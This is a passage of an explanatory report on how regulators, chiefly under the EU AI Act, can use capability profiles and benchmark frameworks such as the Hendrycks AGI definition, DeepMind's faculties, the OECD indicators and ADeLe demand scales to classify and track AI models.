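# Evaluation frameworks that regulators can use to track AI capabilities

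## What regulators need to know and what a capability profile can tell them

AI capability evaluation tests what artificial intelligence systems can do, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks (called items) with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to compare models, and governments have begun to treat them as evidence when deciding which models to supervise. A benchmark usually gives one percentage. Some researchers would replace, or at least supplement, that percentage with a capability profile, which is a set of separate estimates of one system's capabilities, such as reasoning, memory and metacognition (judging what one does and does not know). The approach borrows from psychometrics, the science of measuring human mental abilities.

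The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, imposes legal duties that depend on how general and how capable a model is, but nobody can observe either property directly. An official may therefore have to decide whether to commission a capability profile, accept one from a developer, or act on one that already exists.

### Scores, capabilities and propensities

A capability is what a system can do across many tasks, and evaluators have to infer it from scores that each measure performance on one test. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that practitioners can confuse the quality they set out to assess with the metric they chose for it, and then can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice.

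Suppose half the items in a benchmark require a system to find a fact in a long document, and the other half require a multi-step calculation.

| | Document items correct | Calculation items correct | Average, equal mix | Average, 80:20 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 82% |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 70% | 58% |

With an equal mix of items, the two systems have the same average score. If the test's designer makes 80% of the items document items, System A leads by 24 points, although neither system has changed. An official worried about fraud that requires careful arithmetic would want to know about System B's 90% on arithmetic, which the average doesn't show.

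The separate percentages do not account for how hard the test items are, and 90% on easy sums may be a weaker result than 60% on hard ones. A profile therefore also needs to record how much of a given capability each item requires, which evaluators call the item's demand level. They can then estimate how difficult a task can get before the system usually fails, and they hope this estimate, unlike a percentage, will carry over to new tasks.

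Real systems may not differ as neatly as A and B. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) cites an analysis of language models in which three underlying components accounted for 97% of the variance in benchmark results. If that holds generally, a profile with a dozen entries would be mostly redundant. But the paper also cautions that the populations of models and benchmarks behind such analyses are volatile. And a pattern across the whole population does not rule out an unusual model, which is often what a regulator cares about most.

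Neither a score nor a profile covers propensity, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. Two copies of System B could have the same capability profile even if one was trained to refuse requests for help with fraud and the other goes along with them. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show compliance with the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists capabilities, propensities, affordances (roughly, what a model's tools and access allow it to do) and effects as separate things to be monitored under the Code.

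The difference between a model and a system also complicates capability profiles. A model is the trained component. A system is the product people use, which combines one or more models with an interface, instructions and often tools such as a web browser. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* that the AI Act defines an AI system but not an AI model. They recommend considering system-level components when judging a model's generality, because those components affect its performance. A good search tool, for example, might greatly raise System B's score on document items with no change to the model. Evaluators call the software around a model during a test its harness, and every profile describes a model in a particular harness. Carro and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report the exact version, the settings,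 the tools and the amount of computation allowed along with the result.

### What the EU AI Act requires regulators to judge

The most basic judgement is whether a model is general enough for the Act's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to apply. Article 3(63), quoted by Burden and colleagues, says a GPAI model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition sets no numerical threshold, but the European Commission, which enforces the rules, gave a rough one in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025. A Commission spokesperson explained in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that a model provisionally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and it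 can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had by then identified at least 201 models above that training threshold and another 126 that might qualify.

The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. On Freshfields' reading, a model above the criterion's threshold is not a GPAI model if it only transcribes speech or sharpens images, while a model below the threshold may be one if it shows enough generality. A capability profile would add little for a leading chatbot, which is obviously a GPAI model, but it could help classify a large model built for a narrow task or a small model with a surprisingly wide range of abilities.

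Regulators must also judge whether a GPAI model is capable enough to justify extra duties for its provider, which is harder. The Act reserves these duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The legal test depends on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced GPAI models.

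A model can enter this category in more than one way. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model qualifies if a sound technical assessment, which may draw on "indicators and benchmarks", finds that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Recital 111 gives examples of these criteria, such as the size or quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the level of autonomy and the tools the model can access. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

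A provider whose model is above the threshold may contest that presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it does not present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission may also want to designate a model below the threshold. A capability profile could support either argument. It would also expose a gap in Article 3(64), which does not settle whether a model "matches" the leading models if it exceeds them in reasoning but trails them in memory.

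Regulators also have to judge whether the frontier is moving, because the definition of high-impact capabilities moves with it. A model that matched the most advanced models in 2024 may not match them now. The 10²⁵ threshold does not adjust automatically, but Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when technical progress makes that necessary. A series of profiles could help by showing which capabilities had advanced and which had stalled, whereas a single index would show only that capabilities had risen overall.

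### Why the Act counts computation, and what the count misses

The case for regulating by training compute is mostly practical, since compute is not itself harmful. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it was the most suitable metric available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks and because outsiders can verify it. Compute can also be assessed early. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a similarly titled study for the Commission, estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will exceed the threshold. A capability profile cannot be produced that early, because there is no model to test yet.

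The statistical evidence linking training compute to capability is reasonably good at a coarse level. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs were associated with better prediction of the next piece of text, the task on which developers first train such models. Compute also helps to predict average performance across many tasks, though less strongly. Erben and colleagues do not consider it a reliable guide to performance on an individual task, which is a serious limit for a regulator concerned with one specific ability.

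The link between training computation and capability has also weakened. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so models below any fixed threshold become more capable over time. Developers can also sharply improve particular skills after the main training phase with modest amounts of computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used roughly 20% of the computation for its R1 model in this later phase to strengthen reasoning, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they would probably not have anticipated such a shift a year earlier. Some models also improve their answers by computing for longer when a user asks a question. Recital 111 counts computation meant to enhance a model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so it largely leaves out the computation used to answer users.

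Heim is an author of both studies, but the 2025 study gives compute a narrower role. It still calls compute the best available proxy before deployment, but recommends using it only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and no longer tries to track a fixed level of capability over time. It also suggests raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, on the grounds that 10²⁵ catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Gains in efficiency, however, are a reason to lower the threshold, and no single number can address both concerns. The think tank CERRE (2025) criticises these "unidimensional" thresholds as a departure from the Act's original technologically neutral approach.

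Regulators should probably use compute to flag models early and with little effort, then use capability evidence to sort the flagged models and look for capable ones that the compute count missed.

### Who can demand a test

Capability evidence is of limited use to a regulator who cannot access the model. The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2026, although providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to evaluate a model to check a provider's compliance when the information already requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can request access through an API or other means, including source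 code. A provider that fails to give access risks a fine.

As worded, Article 92 covers only models that are already GPAI models, and its systemic-risk ground covers only those already in the systemic-risk category. An official who is unsure whether a model belongs in either category may have to build the first version of a profile from public access to the model or from the provider's own results.

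The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 (2026) sets out practical details, many of which affect the quality of a profile. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and for the ability to inspect and modify the system while it runs. Providers may not impose technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation. The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which helps keep test items secret. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of infringement.

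Other governments have weaker tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to compel access. The US Department of Commerce set up its Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, also to work through voluntary agreements. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but it does not prescribe a particular capability test. Where a state requires an independent audit, the auditor checks whether a developer has met its legal duties and its own published commitments. A capability profile would matter to the audit only if one of those duties or commitments referred to capability levels.

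### The legal status of capability profiles

As of October 2026, no regulator appears to have adopted a cognitive capability profile as a legal criterion. Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to indicators and benchmarks in general terms, and its only figure is the compute threshold.

The EU has come closest, through research. In October 2025 the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, released six studies by outside experts to inform how the Commission applies the Act. The study by Burden and colleagues proposes assessing a model's generality across a small set of cognitive domains. It sets no numerical thresholds, and according to its front matter, its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. A developer or consultant who presents such a profile as "the EU method" is therefore overstating its official status.

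A profile could plausibly count among the "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" in Article 51, and the Commission could give profiles firmer legal standing by using its power to supplement benchmarks and indicators. For now, a regulator can use a profile as supporting evidence in a decision with stated reasons.

Such evidence has to hold up when the provider challenges it. In proceedings that can lead to a fine, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 gives the provider at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and submit its own evidence. The provider also receives the documents mentioned in those findings, with confidential material redacted. If a profile is among them, the provider's experts will examine its items, harness and scoring, so a regulator should do the same before relying on it.

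### Conditions for relying on a profile

Those questions come down to validity, coverage and comparability.

Validity has two parts. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is meant to measure. A "reasoning" score that mostly reflects memorised answers lacks it. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts results on tasks outside the test. Recital 111 gives both some legal weight by calling for tools and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

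Coverage is the share of the capabilities and risks relevant to a decision that the tests address. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that mathematics benchmarks alone cannot represent a model's full range of capabilities and that coding benchmarks do not help assess biological ones. Regulators also need to know about factors other than capability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's studies, proposes pairing capability triggers with separate safety benchmarks. A further study in the collection, which CADE describes in *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, proposes counting a model's users. A model of middling ability could worry a regulator because it has an enormous number of users, which a cognitive profile would not show.

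Comparability means that equal scores mean the same thing across systems, testers and dates. The definition of high-impact capabilities depends on comparability because it compares one model with the most advanced others. Suppose the Commission's expert tests a new model with a search tool and generous computing time, and compares it with results that a rival developer obtained a year earlier without either. The new model may score higher on every capability in the profile, but the expert would not know how much of the lead came from the model and how much from the tool and computing time.

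## Choosing which capabilities to rate and what to compare them with

Before testing, someone has to decide which capabilities a profile will list and what its scores will be compared with, and both choices affect the result. One framework divides memory between three of its ten capabilities, so a system that remembers nothing loses 30% of the available marks. Another counts memory as one of ten capabilities, and a third puts it on the same scale as knowledge and learning.

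The capability lists in all three frameworks come from research on people, and none of the frameworks was designed for applying the EU AI Act. Two of them measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches the full range of human cognitive abilities. The third is mainly meant to help governments think about work and education. A regulator can still use them, but should expect a poor fit wherever the Act is concerned with something different.

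### Abilities from human intelligence tests

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits also tend to be good at repeating sentences, the method attributes both results to a shared ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, a psychometrician who helped develop the theory, lists 16 broad abilities.

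The best-known attempt to apply the theory to AI is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which has McGrew among its many co-authors. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". It leaves out physical abilities such as touch and motor skills, and adapts the rest into ten domains worth 10% each. The total is an "AGI score", on which 100% means AGI.

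| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems, planning, inferring what others think | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sound and images | 2% | 4% |
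| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, reasoning about and generating images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

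The total more than doubled between the two models, but storage, retrieval and speed did not improve at all. That is useful information for an official, and the total hides it. (Another paper, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), quotes GPT-5's total as 58%, so anyone citing the figure should say which version of the paper it comes from.)

The total also depends heavily on the weights. Suppose an evaluator thinks storing new memories is essential and gives it 28% of the marks, leaving 8% for each of the other nine domains. GPT-5's total drops to about 46%. If the evaluator instead considers it almost irrelevant and gives it 1%, with 11% for each of the others, the total rises to about 63% on the same test results.

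Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weighting for this reason and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects to averaging itself, because excellent results in one domain can make up for a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the point. They say a system with a 90% total but no long-term memory storage would be functionally impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

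A bigger problem for a regulator is that two competent graders could reach different scores, because the framework specifies tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of items. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a strength, since graders can use the best tests available at the time and developers cannot simply train on a known dataset. They also accept that different people could issue their own estimates and that readers would have to decide whether a grader's judgement was reasonable, which would probably not reassure a provider facing a fine.

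The "well-educated adult" is also a description, and no real people took the tests to set the pass mark. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which goes well beyond having a degree. The examples are in English and assume a particular culture.

None of this discredits CHC theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the most empirically validated model of human cognition, though they also point readers to its critics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory, which originated independently, from later choices about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify a result. The paper argues that these choices, which AI researchers make, need to be disclosed. Most of the psychometric research that a developer might cite to support an AGI score is evidence about people.

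### Percentiles against a sample of adults

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a framework in March 2026 that would replace the imagined adult with a measured sample. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, draw on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more broadly and do not adopt CHC theory as their template. They list eight basic faculties:

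- perception, which is extracting and processing sensory information
- generation, which is producing text, speech, movements or computer actions
- attention, which is focusing on what matters
- learning, which is acquiring knowledge or skills
- memory, which is storing and retrieving information over time
- reasoning, which is drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition, which is knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
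- executive functions, which include planning, inhibition and switching between ways of thinking.

Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. An appendix breaks the faculties down into much narrower abilities. Memory, for instance, includes discarding outdated information and remembering to do something when a cue arises.

The protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that developers cannot train on them. A third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Next, to set a human baseline, evaluators give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of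 the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might, for example, be above the median on reasoning but below it on attention.

A percentile against real people is easier to explain to a minister or a court than a percentage of an AGI score, but it can't distinguish between models that outperform everyone in the sample. Two such models would get the same result in mathematics even if one could solve far harder problems. Burnell and colleagues also leave open how to combine many task results into one score per faculty, so two laboratories could follow the protocol and still produce different profiles.

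The paper profiles only three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say existing benchmarks are insufficient to evaluate cognitive capabilities reliably, because many of the good ones are public and because there are large gaps in coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also criticise earlier proposals, including Hendrycks and colleagues', for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

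Google tried to fill the gaps with a public competition on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), a blog post that accompanied the paper, invited entrants to design tests for the four weak areas plus executive functions. The prizes totalled $200,000, entries closed on 16 April, and Google scheduled the results for 1 June 2026. Winning a prize does not amount to the third-party audit that the protocol calls for, and the competition did not ask for human baselines. An official who receives a "DeepMind profile" should therefore ask which tests were used for these five faculties, who checked them, and how many people took them.

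The official should also ask about tools, because the two AGI frameworks treat them differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as a workaround that can hide a model's unreliable memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use. A chatbot that looks up every historical date could therefore score well on memory for facts under Burnell's framework and badly under Hendrycks's. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a history quiz taken with internet access measures search rather than memory. They require at least that the human participants get the same tools as the system.

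Google is also one of the companies whose models the Commission supervises. A regulator could still use the framework, which is public and asks for outside verification, but would want someone other than a developer to choose the tests and collect the baseline.

### Expert ratings on five levels

In June 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. The report presents nine scales that the OECD developed over five years with more than 50 experts. Each scale runs from level 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, for AI that reproduces every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

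The levels are short descriptions in words. On the problem-solving scale, the OECD describes them roughly as follows.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Solve structured problems stated in precise technical terms, such as equations or logical constraints |
| 2 | Combine qualitative reasoning, for example about space or time, with calculation, on problems stated in a field's usual abstractions |
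| 3 | Solve problems described in everyday language by turning them into a structured form, including some social and ethical problems |
| 4 | Notice problems in a complex social setting, work out an approach, and learn from experience |
| 5 | Identify and solve unstructured real-world problems that span several fields, involve social complexity and interact with other problems |

The experts used benchmark results where they could and otherwise relied on their own judgement. The OECD says that benchmarks for language and vision go back decades, while social interaction and creativity lack formal assessments. It published the scales as a beta version and invited criticism.

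The experts finalised their ratings in November 2024. They rated the best AI of any type in each domain, so the nine ratings don't all describe the same system.

| Scale | Rating, November 2024 | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o, only just at this level |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, and Sony's AIBO robot for different reasons |
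| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planning and checking software |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and related generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | Leading computer vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factories |
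| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

A profile of GPT-4o alone would have looked different. The OECD calls language models "typical level 2 systems" for creativity. On problem solving, it considered them closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle, because they were brittle and invented information. Yet they could take problems stated in everyday language, which is a level 3 skill. A system that meets part of level 3 without reliably reaching level 2 fits awkwardly on a scale that is supposed to run from easy to hard.

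The same level can mean different things on different OECD scales, because some compare AI with average people and others with experts. The OECD admits that its scales also place language models' tendency to invent facts at different levels. Its published standard for awarding a level is inconsistent too, since one chapter requires "most aspects" of the capability at that level and another requires all of them. Every rating was a 2 or a 3, but this is little indication of how near AI was to human ability, because the experts deliberately put what AI had achieved on the lower levels and what it had not yet achieved on the upper ones.

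The ratings date from November 2024 and are now historical. They covered an early preview of OpenAI's o1, one of the first "reasoning" models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *From PISA to AI*, a post on its AI policy site, the OECD left later reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek's R1 for the next edition and promised to update the scales in early 2026. A European Commission page on the project also lists keeping the indicators up to date as a priority for 2026. Officials should not use the November 2024 ratings to support any claim about current models until they have an updated edition.

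*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper by the OECD (2026), uses the scales to compare the nine capabilities with what each occupation requires and calculates an "AI Capability Gap" index. A small gap means that AI's capabilities are close to those the job requires. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative support had the smallest gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales-related work. The OECD does not offer the index as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether firms adopt the technology. The index is a sensible use of the scales for a labour ministry, provided that the ministry checks the date of the AI ratings behind it, but it would not help much in deciding whether one company's model poses a systemic risk.

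### From job tasks to demand scales

A fourth list also began with work. Songül Tolan and colleagues, in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (2021), wanted to know which jobs AI research might affect, but few benchmarks resemble a job. They therefore put a layer of 14 cognitive abilities between work tasks and AI benchmarks:

- memory processes
- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
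- auditory processing
- attention and search
- planning, sequential decision-making and acting
- comprehension and compositional expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- mind modelling and social interaction
- metacognition and confidence assessment.

Tolan and colleagues measured how much research was going into the benchmarks linked to each ability, and did not score any model. The list matters to regulators because other researchers have built on it. ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) is a method and test battery whose 18 scales derive from these abilities, with areas of knowledge added. Burden and colleagues also started from the 14 abilities when they chose four domains for the Joint Research Centre's study of how to recognise a general-purpose model.

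ADeLe rates items by demand level, so its scores can be interpreted without a human sample. Experts still write the rating rules, but the scores refer to the difficulty of tasks.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, apply the same idea with their own list, which also has 18 capabilities. It covers memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills. Each item gets a demand level from 0 (capability not needed) to 5. Most adults could meet a level 1 demand, and only a small minority could meet level 5. They used the method to profile six AI systems and asked 410 employees which capabilities mattered in their work. The systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, which is a reason to look at a model's whole profile before asking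 which company made it.

Their paper also explains why a regulator should not simply borrow a list of job skills. O*NET, a large American database of occupations, focuses on the skills that distinguish one adult worker from another. Employers can assume that nearly every applicant can recognise objects, follow a conversation and keep a goal in mind, but an AI system may lack one of these basic capacities and still pass a professional examination.

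### How the frameworks compare

| Framework | Capabilities | Source of the list | Scale | Compared with | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 domains | Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory | 0–10% each, added to 100% | A description of a well-educated adult | GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Burnell and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | 10 faculties | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science | Percentile | A sample of adults with upper secondary education | Hypothetical systems only |
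| OECD indicators | 9 abilities, including physical ones | Human psychology and expert consultation | Levels 1–5 | Human ability, average or expert depending on the scale | Best AI of any type, November 2024 |
| Tolan and colleagues | 14 abilities | Cognitive science | None for individual models | Work tasks | Research activity by ability |
| ADeLe | 18 scales | Tolan and colleagues' list, extended | Demand levels | The difficulty of test items | Profiles of individual language models |
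| Burden and colleagues (Joint Research Centre) | 4 domains | Tolan and colleagues' list | No fixed thresholds | The Act's concept of generality | A proposed method |
| Prunty and colleagues | 18 capabilities | Psychometrics and cognitive science | Demand levels 0–5 | The difficulty of test items, anchored to adults | Six AI systems |

The lists overlap a good deal on reasoning, memory and vision, but differ more on speed, creativity and metacognition. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, whereas Burnell and colleagues would record it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. The OECD has a creativity scale, but Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate creativity objectively. The DeepMind and OECD frameworks both have a heading for metacognition. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains do not, although they cover invented facts, one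 symptom of its absence, under memory retrieval. That difference alone could decide which framework an official chooses if they particularly want to know whether a system recognises the limits of its knowledge.

### Whether human categories suit machines

The practical case for using categories of human ability is strong. Officials, judges and the public already know roughly what memory and planning are, but not what most benchmark names mean. Regulators can also use these categories to relate AI capabilities to existing information about jobs and education. The OECD argues that human abilities are relatively fixed, so a framework based on them should remain informative even as particular benchmarks become too easy.

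The OECD acknowledges that this last argument holds only until AI passes the human level. Language models already have a broader store of facts than any individual, so comparing them with humans can no longer show much progress in general knowledge, though it can still show progress in areas where systems are weak.

The main objection is that the categories came from factor analysis, which found groups of abilities that vary together among people. Language models have different origins and are built differently, so there is no particular reason to expect their abilities to fall into the same groups. For example, a person who can explain a legal argument can almost certainly also remember a conversation from the day before, but a model's skill at explaining the argument is no evidence of whether it can remember the conversation.

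Prunty and colleagues point out that psychometric tests were written for adult humans, are often short, and have probably appeared in models' training data in some form. They give the example of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. A model might pass a test of this ability because the stories resemble ones it has seen, but then fail in an unfamiliar situation.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this worry. It gave 54 openly downloadable language models text versions of 13 classic psychology experiments and compared the results with human data. In one experiment, the subject says whether an item matches one shown a set number of steps earlier. Near-matches misled the models as they mislead people, but the models also raised far more false alarms on ordinary items than people do. When asked to bet on an answer, most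 models always bet the same amount, even some that answered accurately, so a test of metacognition based on bets would have measured very little. Grouping the tasks under cognitive headings in advance did not reliably improve predictions compared with grouping them at random.

That last result gives reason to doubt that a profile shows how a model works internally. But it comes from open models and text adaptations, and it does not rule out a useful grouping.

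Lists of human abilities can also leave out things that machines do. Burnell and colleagues mention perception by LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers, and direct generation of images. They add direct perception of text to their own taxonomy, because language models receive text without seeing or hearing it. The OECD likewise says that future scales may need to cover abilities beyond the human range. A regulator would want to know about such abilities early.

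Burnell and colleagues have a reasonable reply to part of this, which is that their taxonomy concerns what a system accomplishes and takes no position on how. On that reading, "memory" labels a class of tasks, whether or not the system stores information as a brain does. The label is fairly harmless if evaluators test each class of task directly. It becomes misleading when someone uses a good score in one category to infer a missing score in another, as an employer might with a human applicant.

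Human categories are probably worth keeping on those terms. A list derived from how models vary would be harder to explain and could change with each generation. A regulator can reduce the remaining risk by requiring every profile to have an open entry for notable abilities that the human categories miss.

### Which framework suits which question

To judge whether a model is general enough to count as a GPAI model, an official mainly needs to know how broad its capabilities are. The four domains that Burden and colleagues chose for this purpose are the natural starting point, and they require less testing than a longer list would. The DeepMind taxonomy is useful for checking what those domains might miss. Human percentiles are unnecessary here because the Act's criterion is whether a model performs a wide range of tasks competently, and a model could do so while performing worse than most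 adults. Even the rough headings in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework would show that a model limited to transcribing speech is strong in one domain and has very little ability in the others.

A model's high-impact capabilities should be compared with those of the most advanced models rather than with adults' abilities, because Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced models. Demand scales such as ADeLe's fit best because they can separate two models that both outperform nearly everyone, provided the battery contains hard enough items. DeepMind's percentiles would bunch such models together at the top. The OECD's levels are too coarse, and its published ratings do not describe individual models.

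A general cognitive profile does not show whether a model is dangerous in a specific field. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that could create a pandemic pathogen and AI that could run sophisticated cyberattacks on infrastructure separately from AGI. They say that either could arrive before or after AGI, so a low AGI score is not evidence that a model is safe.

The OECD indicators cover the frontier most broadly, since they include robots and specialised software as well as language models, and the OECD does not sell AI. They suit an annual briefing. But a system can improve a great deal without moving up a level on the five-level scales, and the first ratings were already seven months old when they were published. An official deciding when the Act's thresholds need revising would do better to run the same demand-rated battery on each new leading model, and use the OECD's scales to explain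 the results to people outside the field.

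## Building a profile from test results

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026) explains how ADeLe turns thousands of right and wrong answers into a capability profile. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote a rating scale for each of 18 kinds of demand, had a language model rate 16,108 test items on every scale, gave the items to 15 AI models, and worked out the level at which each model began to fail.

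### Writing the scales

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General capabilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and does not know; understanding other minds and social situations; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; applied sciences; formal sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
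| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality; volume |

The last two scales, atypicality and volume, describe the test item rather than a capability, so a profile with 18 entries covers 16 capabilities and areas of knowledge. Atypicality is how unusual an item is, which matters because a model may have memorised the answer to a familiar one. Volume is how much work an item contains. Ten simple sums that count as one question are harder to get entirely right than a single sum, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. Zhou and colleagues also record how hard each answer is to guess, on a separate scale from 0 to 100, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

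Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that defines the levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand), and gives three example items for each one. On the knowledge scales, the levels correspond roughly to stages of education.

| Level | Knowledge that an item requires | People who could answer it (rule of thumb) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary school | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | Middle school | 1 in 10 |
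| 3 | High school | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | Undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5+ | Graduate | 1 in 10,000 |

Zhou and colleagues applied the same tenfold rule to the other scales, so that level 4 would mean similar difficulty on all of them. They have not yet calibrated the levels against real people's results, and one of their examples fits the rule badly. In the Sally–Anne test, a child has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she did not see Anne move it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this might be a level 4 demand for social cognition, but most five-year-olds pass the test. Until someone calibrates the levels, it is safer to compare two models on the same scale than to compare one model's scores on different scales.

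### Rating the items

The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks that were publicly available by the end of 2024. Zhou and colleagues rejected benchmarks on which leading models such as GPT-4 already scored above 75%, and tasks that had several valid answers or required long ones. From an initial 21,996 items, they removed those that seemed to have wrong, subjective or ambiguous answers. They then removed about 12% of the rest because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered correctly.

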